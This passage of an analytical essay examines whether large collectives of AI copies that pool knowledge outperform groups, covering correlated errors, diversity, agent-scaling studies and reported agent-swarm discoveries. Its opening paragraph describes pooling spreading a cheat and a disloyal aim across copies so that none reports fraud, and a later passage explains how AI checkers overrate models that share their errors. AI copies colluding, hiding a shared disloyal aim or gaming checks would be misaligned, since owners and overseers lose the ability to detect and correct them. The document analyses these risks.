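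Good communication spread the cheat as efficiently as it would have spread a real proof. The study also shows why an owner might not want every worker to think alike. Companies often discover fraud because an insider disapproves of it. If a firm's copies agreed about everything, they would all share any disloyal aim, and none would report it. Pooling could spread such an aim from one copy to the rest, as the preference for owls passed from one model to another. Patel concedes part of this in a footnote, saying the principal-agent problem would get worse between the AIs that run the firm and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing about it.

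### Shared blind spots

Groups often judge better than their members because individual mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a company asks N copies to forecast next year's sales and averages the answers. Each forecast has a typical error of s, and any two errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. Each error contributes s² to the variance of the sum, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × s². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

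variance of the group's error = s² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

Adding copies shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves r untouched. Even an infinite group keeps a typical error of s × √r.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for members of human crowds. The table shows the group's typical error if each forecaster's typical error is 10.

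| Forecasters | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | People (r = 0.2) | AI models (r = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 5.29 | 8.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.56 | 8.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 4.48 | 8.78 |

A thousand AI forecasts with this correlation are worth about 1.3 independent ones, while a thousand human forecasts are worth about five. The AI group in the table could still beat the human crowd if each member were accurate enough. With s at 5 instead of 10, its error would be 4.39, slightly lower than the crowd's.

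The measured models came from three different companies. Copies of one model probably make even more similar errors, though their contexts differ and they choose words partly at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that those with the same developer or design made more similar mistakes. On one large multiple-choice test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

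This weakens a common safeguard, in which one AI checks another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrates them, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same answers. They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, if the firms' rankings were unrelated, and 75% if all the firms used one model that always ranked people the same way.

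Voting may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

There are three good replies to the worry about shared mistakes. Members of human organisations share blind spots too, and accountants who trained at the same firm probably make more similar mistakes than strangers do. A shared mistake is also easier to correct, because one change to the model can fix every copy, while a hospital has to retrain its nurses one by one. And the copies don't need to agree when their answers can be checked. In the Colombian test, someone who could recognise a correct answer would have raised the score from 84.3% to 98.4%.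 Programmers can run their code and mathematicians can check a proof. But Patel wants to spend billions of dollars of computation on decisions like a ten-year business strategy, which are much harder to check.

### Diversity and collective discovery

Patel supports his case with the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who argues that a society functions as a "collective brain". Henrich says most inventions recombine ideas people learned from others, so societies invent more when many minds share information freely. By this standard, an AI firm whose millions of workers share everything would seem to be an ideal society.

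In 2016, Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argued that innovation depends on three things: how many people are in contact with one another, how accurately they copy what they learn, and whether they differ enough to produce new variations. AI copies should do extremely well at the first two. But they start with little variation, and pooling removes some of the variation they gain by working in different places.

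Language models already produce less variety than one might want. Kim, Garg and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Fan Wu and colleagues, in which programs written by a model varied less than the programs in its training data. Changing the instructions or adding randomness did not fix this. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found in 2025 that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

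An experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, also from 2016, suggests that groups can share too much. Groups of six people played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make a remedy. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while others were split into subgroups that occasionally exchanged members. The divided groups kept a wider range of partial solutions and were more likely to find the best remedies. But in a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which people searched a map for oil, better-connected groups did better. Sharing seems most likely to hurt when a group can settle on a decent solution early but has to combine separate lines of work to find a better one.

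By the formula for correlated errors, pooling can improve each copy much more than it improves the group. In an invented example, each copy in a large group has a typical error of 10 before pooling, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The group's error is then 10 × √0.5, or 7.1. Pooling reduces each copy's error to 7 but also makes the copies more alike, raising the correlation to 0.95. The group's error becomes 7 × √0.95, or 6.8. Each copy's error falls by 30%, but the group's falls by only 3.5%. If each copy had improved slightly less, the group would have got worse.

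A firm could keep its copies more varied by pooling less often, or by leaving some groups of copies out of each merge. It could also start some copies from different weights, but it couldn't average those weights with the others and would have to share what the copies learned through distillation or notes. Genewein and colleagues consider both a huge collective of similar copies that constantly share what they know and a market of very different specialists. A firm that cared about discovery would probably want a mix of the two.

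### Whether narrow communication is an advantage

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks that people may benefit from being unable to share very much. Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, which starts from the ratio between how much a mind can process and how much it can take in or send out. With 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain and 39 bits a second for speech,

10¹⁷ ÷ 39 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per bit

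A current AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has a link of 400 gigabits a second performs only 2,500 operations for each bit the link can carry. Lawrence argues that because people can say so little of what they think, they have had to form deep models of the world and of one another, and abstractions that express a lot in a few words. A nurse with ten seconds to hand over a patient has to decide what matters, but an AI copy that can send another copy everything in its memory may never learn that skill because it doesn't need it.

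One reply is that models trained on human writing learn the abstractions people have already made. Genewein and colleagues accept this to some degree but are unsure whether it is enough. Another reply is that an AI firm can choose to limit communication between its AIs. Patel suggests in a footnote that AIs may do better to exchange words or other discrete symbols than raw activations, because having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight. This is in tension with his hope of sharing everything, but it seems right. In the Minecraft experiment, no group that passed on its written lessons without merging or correcting them obtained obsidian.

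Lawrence's argument also seems to overlook compression in training. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, and its training text can be thousands of times larger. The model can't memorise all of that text, so it has to find general patterns. Slow speech may be one reason people form abstractions, but limited storage can also lead a mind to form them.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has a related worry that their report calls the abstraction barrier. Current models may be good at recombining human concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. The report gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without the ideas of calculus or gravitation. If models do have this limit,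 a million copies might all be stuck with the same concepts. New concepts also need to be tested against the physical world, and a chemical reaction takes as long for an AI as for a person.

The thought experiment is unfair, however, because no single person before Newton could have reached general relativity either. That took more than two centuries of work by many people with instruments. A fair test would give a collective of AIs the same old books, a laboratory and a long time, and nobody knows how it would do. Genewein and colleagues themselves think a collective might get far beyond human level even if each member stayed behind the barrier.

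### Controlled experiments with groups of agents

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. New people need training, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows much faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs among ten workers to 4,950 among a hundred. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar limits in groups of AI agents, which they attribute to redundant work, lack of diversity and the growing effort needed to coordinate.

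*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. It tested a single agent against four kinds of group, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct contact between workers. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computation budget. Agents in a group could share messages but not weights.

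| Kind of task | Best group compared with one agent | Worst group compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a building game | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the remaining tasks, which used a computer's command line, agents that worked separately gained 2% and groups with a coordinator lost 19%.

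The financial tasks divided easily. One agent could read official filings while another looked at news, and together they covered more than one agent could in the same number of steps. In the game, each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A coordinated group had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that everybody could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Agents in a group also lose information when they condense what they know into messages. That loss is a drawback of the narrow communication that Lawrence values, and exchanging activations might reduce it.

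Groups also tended to do worse than one agent when that agent alone succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, they may need less help with the tasks in these tests, though groups will become able to do harder tasks. The groups' overall error rate was 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and groups with a checker were better at containing mistakes than those without one.

These results come from small groups and from models released in 2025 or earlier. The experiments also fixed the total budget, which is the right way to find out whether a group uses computation efficiently, but a company with a valuable problem can give every agent a full budget instead of dividing one agent's budget among many.

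### Ten thousand agents and a problem in mathematics

OpenAI did that in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of six Millennium Prize problems still open, each worth $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's agents proved that a flow can break down this way when the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it.

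OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents shared what they learned while working on the problem. The agents all ran the same unreleased model, and OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly a hundred agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a flow, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and put that solution in their instructions. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received a summary of these insights and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the answer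 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

The agents pooled their findings in writing, using messages within groups and the summaries between groups. OpenAI describes no merging of weights between agents. It replaced the model during the run when a version with more training became available, but doesn't say whether that training used any of the agents' work. Copying a new model is enough to upgrade every AI worker in the middle of a project, which no human organisation can do with its staff.

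The agents communicated less than the phrase "mind meld" in Patel's essay suggests. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. Like the divided groups in Derex and Boyd's game, OpenAI's groups worked apart for a time and then shared their best ideas.

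If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a hundred years of continuous work. That is far less than the yardstick Genewein and colleagues use, which is ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts. On one problem, a group of copies did what the world's mathematicians had failed to do for generations. A superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would have to do as well in nearly every field, including those where computers can't check the answers.

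Shared aims probably helped too. An agent with a promising idea had no reason to keep it secret until it could publish, whereas mathematicians do. Credit for this work is in dispute. OpenAI began after hearing rumours of a result, which turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that did happen, the models' weights had pooled something learned from people.

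In the same month, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a biological discovery by a large group of agents, to which its scientists gave only high-level direction. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, and researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent had noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA by eye. A search like this could succeed even if the agents exchanged nothing, since only one of them has to look in the right place. The discovery is therefore good evidence for the value of having many copies, but it provides little evidence about pooling.

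Groups that share only text may do unusually well at mathematics, because nearly everything one agent needs to tell another about a proof can be written down and a computer can reject the mistakes. OpenAI's agents found the proof in less than four days. Running a hospital or a car factory involves habits that are harder to describe and results that take years to appear. Merging might add more there, but no one has compared large groups of copies that merge what they learn at work with equally large groups that only exchange notes.

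Merging could also matter after a project ends. A mathematician who has spent years on fluids brings an intuition for the subject to the next problem. OpenAI's agents left a proof and a very long record of their work, and a new copy can read the proof and parts of the record. To give every future copy the experience of all 10,000 agents, OpenAI would have to train a model on that record, including the many approaches that failed.
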